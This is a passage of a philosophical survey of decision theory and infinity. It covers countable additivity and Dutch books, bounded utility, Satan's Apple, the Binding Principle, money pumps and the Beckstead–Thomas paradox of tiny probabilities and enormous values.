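P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many events. If Gabriel's credence in each planet is zero, the right-hand side is zero, although he is certain that God will pick one. If his credence in each were the same positive number, say one in a billion, two billion planets would have a total probability of 2. So countable additivity rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers.

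Countable additivity also protects against Satan's bets. Bet n is favourable only to someone whose credence in planet n is below 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1). These limits (1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on) add up to less than 1/2. Someone with countably additive credences that add up to 1 must therefore find at least one bet unfavourable.

### Should credences be countably additive?

The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended fair infinite lotteries even though he knew they were open to Dutch books. Howson (2024) recounts in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti objected to countable additivity because it forces people to put nearly all their credence on finitely many tickets. He thought a purely formal axiom should not dictate such a biased opinion. He therefore counted credences as coherent if no finite set of bets could exploit them, and Gabriel's credences meet this standard.

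Richard Pettigrew, in a 2020 book on Dutch books, used McGee's example to reject the argument for countable additivity. He argued that because Bill's credences are countably additive and he still loses, being vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book cannot be a sign of irrational credences. Lopez-Wild (2026) replies in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that this treats two different kinds of book as one. Bill's running totals can be arbitrarily large, while Gabriel's always stay between −2 and 1. The statistician D. A. Freedman showed that when running totals stay within fixed limits, only someone whose credences violate countable additivity is vulnerable to a Dutch book. Such losses are avoidable, and Lopez-Wild argues that avoidable sure losses are the ones that indicate irrationality.

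Lopez-Wild also gives a second version of the restriction, which does not work. It admits only books in which the expected value of the first n bets approaches that of the whole series. No Dutch book can meet this condition if the expected values are calculated from the victim's own credences. Gabriel, for instance, values the first n bets at nearly 1, but knows that the whole series will cost him more than 1. The argument needs Freedman's limit on running totals instead. Even then, de Finetti could answer that Gabriel can also avoid the loss by taking only finitely many of the bets.

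The mathematician Lester Dubins found a problem for fair infinite lotteries that does not involve betting. Someone will announce a whole number, 0 or greater. On hypothesis A, the number comes from a fair lottery over all such numbers. On hypothesis B, each number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. An agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. If the number is 7, which has probability 1/256 on B and zero on A, the usual rule for learning from evidence makes her certain of B. Any other number would have the same effect, so she knows before the announcement that she will become certain of B, even though she is still undecided.

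De Finetti attributed this to the surprises of infinity. Howson considers it a real inconsistency and proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each of a countable set of propositions has probability 1, then the proposition that they are all true also has probability 1. In a fair infinite lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1, but they can't all be true, so the rule excludes the lottery. Howson leaves open whether to adopt full countable additivity. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, instead modifies the Dutch book framework so that one may keep the lottery and give up countable additivity. Dubins's example seems a better reason than Gabriel's losses to distrust the lottery, because the agent cannot avoid the problem by turning down bets.

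Dubins's agent has non-conglomerable credences, meaning that her credence in a proposition is below some number, but her credence in it given each possible answer to some question is above that number. Countable additivity does not prevent this when the question has uncountably many answers. Suppose Gretel throws a dart at random at a square board, and her credence is 1/3 that it will land in a vertical strip covering a third of the board. Now pair each vertical line in the strip with a single point outside it, so that every point outside belongs to exactly one pair. If she learned only that the dart had hit a certain line or its partner point, she would be almost sure that it had hit the line, which contains infinitely many points. Her credence in the strip would therefore rise from 1/3 to nearly 1 whichever pair she learned about. Arntzenius and colleagues turn this into a sure loss with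 only two bets. Before she learns the pair, she agrees to pay $3 if the dart is in the strip and receive $2 if it is not. Afterwards, she agrees to receive $2 if it is in the strip and pay $3 if it is not, so she loses $1 wherever the dart landed.

Anyone who ruled out Gretel's credences would also have to deny that she can have credences conditional on events of probability zero, such as the dart hitting one particular line or its partner. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this option because it leaves no account of what she should believe when she learns that such an event has happened.

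### Should utilities have an upper bound?

McGee's bets need prizes that grow without limit. Suppose nothing could leave Bill more than 1,000 units above or below his present position. The prize is $765 on bet 8 and $1,533 on bet 9, so Ivan can offer only the first eight bets on the stated terms. Bill can take all eight, which together have an expected value of about 1.996.

The best argument for a bound generalises this. If no prize exceeds 1,000 units, a prize with a chance of 1/2ⁿ adds at most 1,000/2ⁿ to the expected value, which approaches zero as n grows. For someone with countably additive credences, the value of the whole series is then the limit of the value of its first n bets, so favourable bets cannot add up to a sure loss. A comment on the LessWrong post *Trust in Bayes* credits McGee with this observation.

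One objection is that nobody will make infinitely many bets. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee concedes that the example has no practical importance, but would still find it surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. The post accepts a bound on utility, partly because its author imagines better and better utopias and finds that the improvements shrink. One commenter compares McGee's bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how the terms are grouped. Mathematicians conclude from such series that some series have no sum, rather than that there is a largest whole number.

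McGee was also reluctant to accept a bound. Russell and Isaacs (2020) quote McGee's objection in *Infinite Prospects*: with a bound, there must be some future date such that a thousand years of utter happiness starting then would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. Goodsell (2023) restates the objection in *Unbounded Utility*, using numbers of lives in place of years, and notes that Beckstead and Thomas use the argument too. Suppose the value of n happy lives is already very near the bound, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

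- On heads, the world contains one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar. On tails, 100n people are born, but only n survive infancy and have happy lives.
- On heads, the same person lives without the extra bar. On tails, all 100n people have happy lives.

If n is large enough, a bounded utility function ranks the gamble with the chocolate bar higher. Goodsell calls this ridiculous, because the other gamble has an equal chance of saving 99n more lives. The objection is hard to dispute, and it does not depend on infinitely many bets.

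A bound on each person's utility also fails to protect a group from a sure loss. Arntzenius and colleagues divide Ivan's bets among infinitely many people so that nobody risks more than $1. Four people share bet 2, each risking $1 to win $2.25, and ten share bet 3, each risking $1 to win $2.10. Everyone has a favourable bet and nobody can win more than $3, but the group is certain to lose a dollar. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) explore the general conflict between the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for everyone and the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better.

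### Do infinite Dutch books prove anything?

Arntzenius and colleagues want neither restriction. They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for a chance of a longer life, however small the chance, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, and only an unbounded utility function can represent them.

They then ask why a Dutch book would reveal irrationality. They think the best answer is that someone who judges every bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable, which conflicts with her knowledge that it guarantees a loss. But Eve judges every piece of apple worth taking without being committed to taking them all. If infinitely many favourable deals can make a bad package, so can infinitely many favourable bets. An infinite Dutch book therefore does not reveal irrationality, even if a finite one does.

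The comparison with Eve is inconclusive because her ruin comes from a penalty that belongs to no particular piece, whereas the result of a package of bets is just the sum of the separate results. Bill's bets are a better counterexample because their results add up in this way. Someone who insists on both bounded utilities and countably additive credences can still reject it and hold that, for rational agents, good bets always make a good package. But they need to support those restrictions with something other than the Dutch books.

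### Russell and Isaacs's diagnosis

Russell and Isaacs look for the fault in how an agent's preferences respond to information. Their character Lin values money linearly, so her ticket for the St Petersburg game, with its endlessly doubling prizes, is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger across town offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical game in exchange for hers. A taxi there and back costs $50, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket now seems far better than the $116 she would get by swapping, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, because every possible prize is finite.

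Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has countably many possible answers, each with positive probability. Under the principle, an agent who considers B at least as good as A given every answer must consider B at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better given some answer. Given any result for her own ticket, Lin prefers the stranger's, and given any result for the stranger's, she prefers her own. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other overall, which is impossible. With "finitely many" in place of "countably many", the principle is in effect Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a central part of standard decision theory.

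Russell and Isaacs prove that, for agents who can rank all their options and satisfy the usual axioms for finite gambles, the principle holds exactly when there is no endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. The principle allows infinite value. Someone can satisfy it while preferring any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park. No real-valued utility function, bounded or not, can represent her preferences. Bill violates the principle because he values each of $2, $4, $8 and so on twice as much as the one before.

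Arntzenius and colleagues excuse Bill partly because, whatever set of bets he chooses, some other set is better. Russell and Isaacs reply that this does not excuse Lin, who could have stayed at home. Another defence, which Arntzenius and colleagues give for similar two-step losses, is that each of her choices was faultless when she made it, and that she only lacked control over her later self. But the same defence would excuse people who violate Savage's finite principle, so anyone who accepts that principle because it prevents such losses has the same reason to accept the countable one. This argument is strong because it relies on just two decisions. Even so, Russell and Isaacs are unsure about the countable principle because it rules out Methuselah's preferences, which also seem fine to them.

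Later work has tried to defend unbounded utility. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) presents a decision theory that is compatible with it. Goodsell accepts that the St Petersburg gamble is then better than each of its possible outcomes, so whoever takes it is certain to be disappointed. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives such gambles precise infinite expected values, so that a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. Russell and Isaacs had already argued that no outcome could have exactly the same value as the gamble, because anything worth more than every finite sum would be better than a gamble that always pays a finite sum. More precise infinite values do not help Bill, since his complete set of bets is worth exactly −1.

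### Which remedies also work without chance

Several of these remedies deal with one puzzle and leave the others untouched. "Yes" means that the remedy prevents the loss:

| Remedy | Airtight Dutch book | Integer lottery | Gretel's dartboard | Satan's Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utilities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Countably additive credences | No | Yes | No | No |
| Countable Sure Thing Principle | Yes | No | No | No |
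| Choosing a whole profile, or binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eve's utilities are already bounded, and countable additivity is irrelevant because she is not betting. Bounded utility would not help the bank's customer either. If he valued r roubles at r/(r+1), which never exceeds 1, each offer would still improve his position and he would still finish with nothing.

The Countable Sure Thing Principle does not apply to Gretel's pairs, because there are uncountably many of them and each has probability zero. Nor does it apply to Gabriel's planets, because none of them has positive real probability, or to Eve, because she has no uncertainty about the world. If Eve is unsure only about her later choices, sure-thing reasoning favours taking the next piece, because taking it is dominant.

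Only the remedy of Arntzenius and colleagues covers all four cases, and it requires an agent who can choose a whole profile at once or bind herself. If Gretel can commit herself before the dart lands, she can rule out the second bet and avoid the loss. If she cannot, they say that she will accept both bets and lose a dollar, as she foresaw from the start, but will not have acted irrationally.

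## Whether a foreseeable loss shows that the agent is irrational

Gretel and Eve both foresee their losses, and Arntzenius and colleagues consider neither of them irrational. But Alex pays three dollars to get back the type of computer he started with, and if he knows which trades are coming, philosophers usually take his loss as a sign that his preferences are irrational. Eve loses far more than Alex by following standard decision theory, so her loss might count against the theory.

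### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself. Meacham states their defence as a general principle, the Binding Principle, which they confirmed in correspondence. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The principle should cover only rules whose advice depends solely on the agent's present credences, utilities and options. Without this restriction, it would also cover a rule that tells agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. The advice to minimise is absurd, which is a reason to reject the rule even though that advice affects only agents who can't bind themselves.

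Even with this restriction, the principle affects disputes that have nothing to do with infinity. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer than people who take both. Evidential theorists therefore ask causal theorists, "Why ain'cha rich?" One reply is that evidential theorists do worse in other cases. Meacham retells an example that Arntzenius published in 2008, about ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game, and a bettor must back one of the teams each time:

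| Bet | If the team wins | If the team loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, an evidential theorist backs the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still backs the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time, and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

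An evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so under the Binding Principle her losses don't count against evidential decision theory. The causal theorist's smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem still count against causal decision theory, because the predictor may have made the prediction before she was born, when no commitment of hers could influence it. So the principle implies that Eve's ruin doesn't count against causal decision theory, but it also strengthens a well-known argument against that theory.

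### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham compares the Binding Principle with an earlier defence of causal decision theory. In a story from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and will die if Death is waiting in the city he chooses. Death chose a city weeks ago, using a very reliable prediction of where the man would go. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is evidence that Death is there, so causal decision theory then favours the other city.

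If the man could toss a coin that Death could not predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving. Some defenders of causal decision theory might therefore say that its unstable advice is not a defect, since it affects only people without such a coin. Meacham finds this unconvincing, because a man with an unpredictable coin faces a different problem. Omniscience would also be useful, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who lack it. Similarly, Eve faces a different problem if a contract limits her to a million pieces, so good advice for that case doesn't help her when she has no contract.

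Meacham does accept a weaker excuse: if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then no rule is to blame for it. This doesn't help standard decision theory, because other rules do avoid the result. Meacham sketches one called cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act at the start. It evaluates a complete strategy S, which specifies what to do in every possible decision problem, by the formula

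CoEU(S) = Σ c₀(w : S) × u₀(w).

Here c₀(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in the possible world w on the supposition that she follows S, and u₀(w) is her initial utility for w. The sum is over all possible worlds. The agent can still respond to new information, because a strategy can specify different acts when her credences change.

The theory has unwelcome results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Going and staying sober would be best, so according to the theory, she should go, even though she will probably drink. The evidential version of the theory also implies that people should leave $1,000 behind in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

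The theory doesn't fully protect Eve either because, as Meacham notes, it permits her to stop but doesn't require her to. No strategy is best for her, so suppose she may follow any strategy worth at least 0.999. She may then take the first ten pieces and stop. But when she reaches piece 11, she may take it, because "take the first eleven and stop" is also a permitted strategy. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she can take them all without choosing a forbidden act.

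McClennen's and Gauthier's theories can require Eve to stop taking pieces, at least once she has committed herself to a plan, but then she has to refuse a piece that would leave her better off. Meacham is right that her ruin is relevant even though she cannot bind herself. But all the rival theories also have counterintuitive results, so her ruin is only one consideration among several, as Meacham accepts.

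### Which losses count against an agent

In a pragmatic argument, one infers from the resulting losses that an agent or theory is irrational. Bales defends causal decision theory by arguing that such an argument works only if the loss is avoidable, foreseeable and uncompensated. A farmer whose crops die in a drought could not have avoided the loss. A traveller whose train breaks down could not have foreseen the delay. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire loses the premium but is compensated by the protection.

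Eve's loss appears to meet all three conditions. She could refuse the pieces, she knows what will happen if she doesn't, and the apple is poor compensation for leaving the Garden. One could reply that she cannot avoid the loss *rationally*, since refusing any piece would be irrational. Bales mentions this reply but doesn't rely on it.

The defence depends instead on why an avoidable loss would show that a sequence of choices was irrational. Bales's reason is that the agent could have chosen a sequence she prefers. But whichever sequence Eve chooses, there is another available to her that she prefers. By this standard, every sequence open to her is irrational, whatever theory she follows. Her loss therefore does not count against causal decision theory in particular.

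One objection is that taking ten pieces leaves Eve better off than when she started, while taking them all leaves her much worse off. Bales replies that people tend to give too much weight to the status quo. If it is irrational to knowingly end up worse off than one could have been, it should not matter where one began.

Gustafsson disagrees, and distinguishes between exploiting an agent and making her forgo a sure benefit. An agent is exploited if she pays for what she could have kept for nothing. But if she can choose any sum below $100, she forgoes a sure benefit without being exploited, because whatever she picks, a larger sum was available. Gustafsson thinks only exploitation should count as a sign of irrationality in pragmatic arguments, since otherwise these arguments would imply that people with reasonable preferences are irrational.

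Bales is right that the starting point can be arbitrary, but the case against taking every piece does not depend on the starting point. Even if every sequence is worse than some other, a theory that leads the agent to an outcome worth −9 gives worse guidance than one that leads her to an outcome worth 0.999. Bales's argument shows that the usual test cannot count against causal decision theory here, but it does not refute this comparison.

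Bales also accepts that the theory may not apply in some infinite cases, but suggests it may be enough that it agrees with the correct complete theory in finite ones. This makes losses in finite cases more damaging. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers a buyer two boxes, of which he may buy one for $1 or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

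At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's credence that the first box contains money and his credence that the second does must add up to at least 1. His credence is therefore at least 1/2 for one of the boxes. By the causal theorist's calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. But any box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses 25 cents on average.

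In a longer version, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents the day before it takes place. The buyer expects that he would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have kept his money by paying nothing on either day. He has only a few options, so he cannot excuse the loss by saying that for every plan there was a better one.

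### Jacob's Ladder

Martin Peterson's Jacob's Ladder, published in 2016, is another case in which following expected utility theory seems to lead to a foreseeable loss. Jacob receives a series of favourable bets that depend on coin tosses, and if he bets for ever, he will lose his stake with probability 1. Peterson concludes that pragmatic arguments have less force than philosophers usually suppose, not that expected utility theory is wrong.

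Jacob repeatedly bets his whole stake on a fair coin. Heads triples it and tails wipes it out. Each bet has an expected value of 1.5 times the stake, so it looks favourable. After ten bets he has one chance in 1,024 of holding 59,049 times his original stake, which gives an expected value of about 58 times that stake. If he never stops, tails eventually comes up and he loses everything.

Bales replies that Jacob cannot both foresee his ruin and have good reason to bet. Suppose that refusing a bet ends the offers. Let c be Jacob's credence that he will go on betting for ever if he accepts this bet, and suppose he otherwise expects to stop straight after it. Accepting is then worth

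c × 0 + (1 − c) × 1.5 = 1.5 × (1 − c)

times his stake, while refusing leaves him with the stake itself. He should therefore accept only if c is below 1/3. If he is certain that he will bet for ever, expected utility theory tells him to refuse. If he thinks he will probably stop, he should accept, but then he does not foresee certain ruin. He could also treat his later choices as chance events, with some probability that he stops each time. In that case, the chance of a gain compensates him for the risk of a loss.

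This reply works if Jacob predicts his own choices sensibly. If he has already accepted fifty bets, each time expecting to stop after the next one, he has good evidence that his predictions are unreliable. His mistake is then about himself, as Donald's was, and doesn't come from expected utility theory. Eve's case is harder because taking a piece is dominant, so her reason to take it does not depend on what she predicts.

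### What would happen to money-pump arguments

A money-pump argument infers that an agent's preferences are irrational from the fact that she can be exploited. Bartha and colleagues find no obvious fault in Eve's preferences, and they conclude that if binding, deliberation and the other proposed remedies all fail to protect her, such arguments are invalid.

That would be a serious loss for the case for transitive preferences. In Gustafsson's main example, set in 1955, a university dean has three contracts:

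- A, a full professorship at $5,000
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because it pays much more. If she looks ahead, she can avoid paying for one exchange after another until she is back where she started. Gustafsson therefore describes a different pump, which exploits her foresight. The candidate already holds A and knows the dean's plan:

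1. The dean offers to let her keep A and leave at once for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to exchange A for C.

She would accept C at the third step, so at the second step she is choosing between B and C, and would accept B. At the first step, she is therefore choosing between B and A minus $20. She prefers A minus $20, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying.

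Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend transitivity and two other axioms of expected utility theory, completeness and independence. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank any two options, and independence requires her ranking of two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in a lottery. If exploitability doesn't show that an agent is irrational, all three axioms need other support. Someone could still object that the candidate's preferences leave her with no best contract, but this is unlikely to persuade her if each of her three comparisons seems reasonable to her. The $20 loss was meant to be an objection she could not dismiss so easily.

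Eve's case need not have such wide consequences, because it involves infinitely many offers. One could accept money-pump arguments for finite series but reject them for infinite series, as one can with dominance arguments.

Bales's defence of causal decision theory may seem to excuse the candidate too, because every outcome open to her is also worse than another by her own preferences. She prefers C to A, B to C, A to B, and A to A minus $20. But she lacks a best outcome because of her preferences, since someone with transitive preferences would always have at least one unbeaten contract among the three. By contrast, Eve has no best selection of apple pieces even though her preferences are transitive.

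A rule for choosing between several options, which Gustafsson takes from Thomas Schwartz, also separates the two cases. It forbids an option if the agent prefers some other option both to that one and to everything she ranks below it. The rule forbids A minus $20, because the candidate prefers A both to A minus $20 and to B, the only option she ranks below A minus $20. It permits A, B and C, so it can forbid her payment without forbidding everything else she might do. In Eve's case, it forbids every selection, because with transitive preferences anything better than a selection is also better than whatever she ranks below that selection.

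Gustafsson goes further and argues that expected utility maximisers with foresight are safe even in infinite pumps. In the main example, each trade in an endless series gives the agent more money, and refusing a trade lets her leave with her gains. If she accepts every trade, she must return all the money and pay a penalty. Suppose rationality required her to accept every trade. At the first offer, she would foresee that accepting leads to the penalty, while refusing lets her keep what she has. So she should refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

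Gustafsson's argument works in the main example only because a refusal there ends the offers. In the original Satan's Apple, Eve is still offered the remaining pieces after she refuses one. Taking piece 1 is then better for her even if she foresees taking all the others, so no contradiction follows from supposing that she should take every piece, and the argument fails in her case.

Gustafsson tentatively advises the agent in the main example to refuse the first trade. Any plan to stop after a particular number of gains would be arbitrary, and she would have no reason to follow it when the time came. Refusing the first trade avoids exploitation, but she gives up even the first free dollar. Gustafsson also considers letting a random device refuse each trade with some small fixed probability. This would eventually stop her if she accepted the result and didn't roll again.

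Defenders of resolute choice face a further difficulty. If Eve can rationally keep to a plan to stop, the candidate can rationally keep to a plan to refuse all three offers, and the dean gets nothing. Gustafsson objects that at the third step the candidate would be choosing A while preferring C, which is irrational. If she stopped wanting C, she would escape the pump, but only by giving up the cyclic preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. Gustafsson applies the objection to choosing against one's preferences only to cases with finitely many options. This leaves room to treat Eve differently from the candidate, though a defender would still have to explain how Eve should choose her stopping point.

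*Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* argues that a competent reasoner can be exploited only if she decides separately about issues she could have decided together. Deciding everything together is fairly easy at a single time, but can be difficult when the decisions are spread over years. On this view, money pumps support only the conditional advice that someone who wants to be able to decide things separately should satisfy the constraints. The candidate has reason to follow this advice, since she could then deal with the dean's offers as they came. Eve's preferences are already transitive, but it still isn't safe for her to decide piece by piece.

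### When not every choice can be right

Satan argues that because Eve should take each piece, she should take them all. Andrew Bacon's *A Paradox for Supertask Decision Makers* (2011) describes two other puzzles that test this kind of inference. In both, an agent can respond rationally to any one of infinitely many decision problems, but not to all of them.

A simple example shares the key feature of the second puzzle. Ada receives offers at one minute after noon, half a minute after noon, a third of a minute after noon, and so on. Every offer comes after infinitely many others, so there is no first one. Ada remembers all her earlier choices. The right choice is to accept an offer if she has accepted none before it, and to reject it otherwise. She gets a small prize for each right choice, and whatever she does now, she can still win all the later prizes.

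Whatever she has done before, one of the two answers is right, and she is free to give it. She can also get any finite number of choices right. For example, if she accepts the offer at 1/101 of a minute and rejects the hundred that follow, all hundred rejections are right. But she cannot be right every time:

1. Suppose she is always right, and accepts the offer at 1/10 of a minute.
2. Then she must have rejected every earlier offer, including the one at 1/11 of a minute and all those before it.
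3. But in that case she was wrong to reject the offer at 1/11 of a minute, because she had accepted nothing before it. So she cannot have accepted at 1/10 of a minute or, by the same reasoning, at any other time.
4. She must therefore have rejected every offer. But then every rejection was wrong, because she never accepted anything.

She cannot even limit herself to finitely many mistakes. If she did, the offers before her earliest mistake would form another series with no beginning, in which she made no mistakes. The same argument shows that she cannot avoid mistakes in that series either.

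Suppose rationality requires Ada to choose rightly on each occasion. If infinitely many requirements always combined into one, rationality would also require her to choose rightly on all the occasions together, which she cannot do. Bacon therefore suggests that rationality may require compliance at each point in such a sequence without requiring compliance at all the points together. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that a series of choices can have no beginning. But Eve's series has a first offer, so this denial would not by itself rule out her case.

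The inference from "each" to "all" fails for Ada on logical grounds. Eve can take every piece, so logic does not rule out a rational requirement to do so. Still, Ada's case shows that Satan needs to defend the inference, and Eve's score of −9 is a good reason to reject it. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve must take every piece in the no-influence case, but their dominance argument supports only a separate requirement for each piece, not a requirement to take them all.

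### Whether a sequence can be irrational by itself

Some philosophers hold that if each of Eve's choices is rational, she is not irrational. Brian Hedden defends a view of this kind. He argues that an agent can choose only between the acts available to her at a given moment, and taking infinitely many pieces is never one of them. Bales points out that pragmatic arguments assume that sequences of choices can be rational or irrational, so they fail if this view is right. We then could not call Eve irrational for her loss, but we also could not infer from the dean's $20 that the candidate is irrational.

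The view is hard to accept in everyday cases. Suppose someone spends Monday building a shed and Tuesday pulling it down, and foresaw on Monday that he would do both. Even if each day's work suited his preferences that day, he has wasted two days, and it is natural to think he has managed his time irrationally. People who accept norms for whole sequences of choices can say so without finding a mistake on either day.

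Such norms cannot require Ada to be right every time, because that is impossible. "Do not take infinitely many pieces" is a better candidate, because Eve can obey it by stopping after ten. But after any finite number of pieces, she has not broken it and can still obey it if she takes the next one. The norm therefore never requires her to refuse a particular piece. By contrast, the man with the shed could have stopped on Tuesday morning, before undoing Monday's work.

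A norm for sequences can still guide Eve if she can settle on a plan in advance. If she fails to, she makes a mistake at a definite time, and one can criticise her for that choice without judging the whole sequence. If she can't make a plan she will keep to, and none of her choices affects the others, she can obey the norm only by refusing infinitely many pieces, each of which she has decisive reason to take. Anyone who accepts both the norm and those reasons must conclude that she is irrational whatever she does. That position is consistent, but it means criticising her for something she could not rationally have avoided. It seems better to call her ruin a misfortune, and to call only those agents irrational who could have made a plan and kept to it.

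## Trading a little certainty for a much larger prize

An agent with transitive preferences who accepts only offers that are favourable given the past must end a finite series with something she prefers to what she had at the start. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a finite series in which that conclusion is hard to believe.

A woman on her deathbed has a ticket from God, good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. She makes 50,000 swaps within an hour and dies that night.

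| Swaps made | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 | 9.0 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.500 | 5.0 × 10⁶⁹² |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 | 4.5 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁵ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Every swap multiplies her expected years by 9.99. If the devil never stopped offering swaps and she took them all, her expected years would grow without limit while her chance of any extra life fell to zero, so she would end up certain to die. Satan's Apple has the same drop at the limit, but here a large finite number of swaps is enough to make death almost certain.

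Eve agrees that she is worse off with the whole apple, but a woman who maximises expected years thinks she is better off with the last ticket than with the first. Binding is no use to her, because she would choose the last of the 50,001 tickets if she could pick any of them at the start. If she is making a mistake, it is in how she values a single ticket, not in how she handles a series.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

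Beckstead and Thomas call a theory of value *reckless* if, for any sure payoff and any chance, however tiny, that chance of some larger finite payoff is better. They call a theory *timid* if, however strictly one defines "slight", there is some payoff for which no finite increase in size can outweigh a slight fall in probability.

A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must violate transitivity. If a theory is not timid, some larger payoff makes up for each slight fall in probability, so one can build a series of improvements like the devil's, starting with one year for certain. After finitely many steps, the probability is as low as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last prospect above the first, which makes it reckless.

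The definition of timidity ensures that the falls can't keep getting smaller without ever passing some threshold. Any probability near enough to the threshold counts as close to it, so one slight fall reaches the threshold and another goes past it.

### The case for taking every swap

Recklessness looks better when other people's lives are at stake. In *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, Francis changes the tickets so that each one saves ten times as many lives as the last. Each additional ticket then raises the expected number of lives saved almost tenfold. If every life matters equally, it is hard to say why anyone should ever stop taking tickets. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) accepts recklessness, under the name "fanaticism", and argues that rejecting it has less plausible implications.

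A reckless theory also ranks some gambles above every prize they offer, as happens in the St Petersburg game with unbounded utility. Beckstead and Thomas derive this without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility. If a theory is reckless, then for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a half chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a quarter chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ for every n ≥ 1 is then better than each of its prizes.

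If a one-in-a-trillion chance of enough finite years is better than a certain century, the same chance of infinitely many years must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are very confident, correctly, that nobody can ever achieve infinite value. They can spend their resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into infinite payoffs. If they are reckless, they will probably choose the research and continue it for as long as they have any doubt that infinite value is impossible. This seems a more serious problem for recklessness than the deathbed case, because evidence that the project is failing can never persuade them to stop.

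### The case for refusing one

A timid woman stops early and very probably lives. But a different series of offers causes trouble for timid theories. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large.

An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This seems a great improvement. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 with a fault. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and none if it has a fault. This final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, and by transitivity it is better than the original, which contradicts the timid ranking. These steps are harder to refuse than the devil's, because each one risks a single life with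 a probability of one in a thousand and in return gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people.

Another objection is that a timid theory's ranking of our options can depend on distant events that we can't affect. Suppose the theory ranks a 50.1% chance of saving a billion people above a 50% chance of saving a trillion. Suppose also that a stranger in a distant galaxy has already given a billion of these people a 50% chance of rescue, whatever anyone here does. We can then add either a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people or a 50% chance of saving the other 999 billion. The second is obviously better, but the theory still favours the first, because the total chances, including the stranger's contribution, are the same as before. Without the stranger, it could favour the second.

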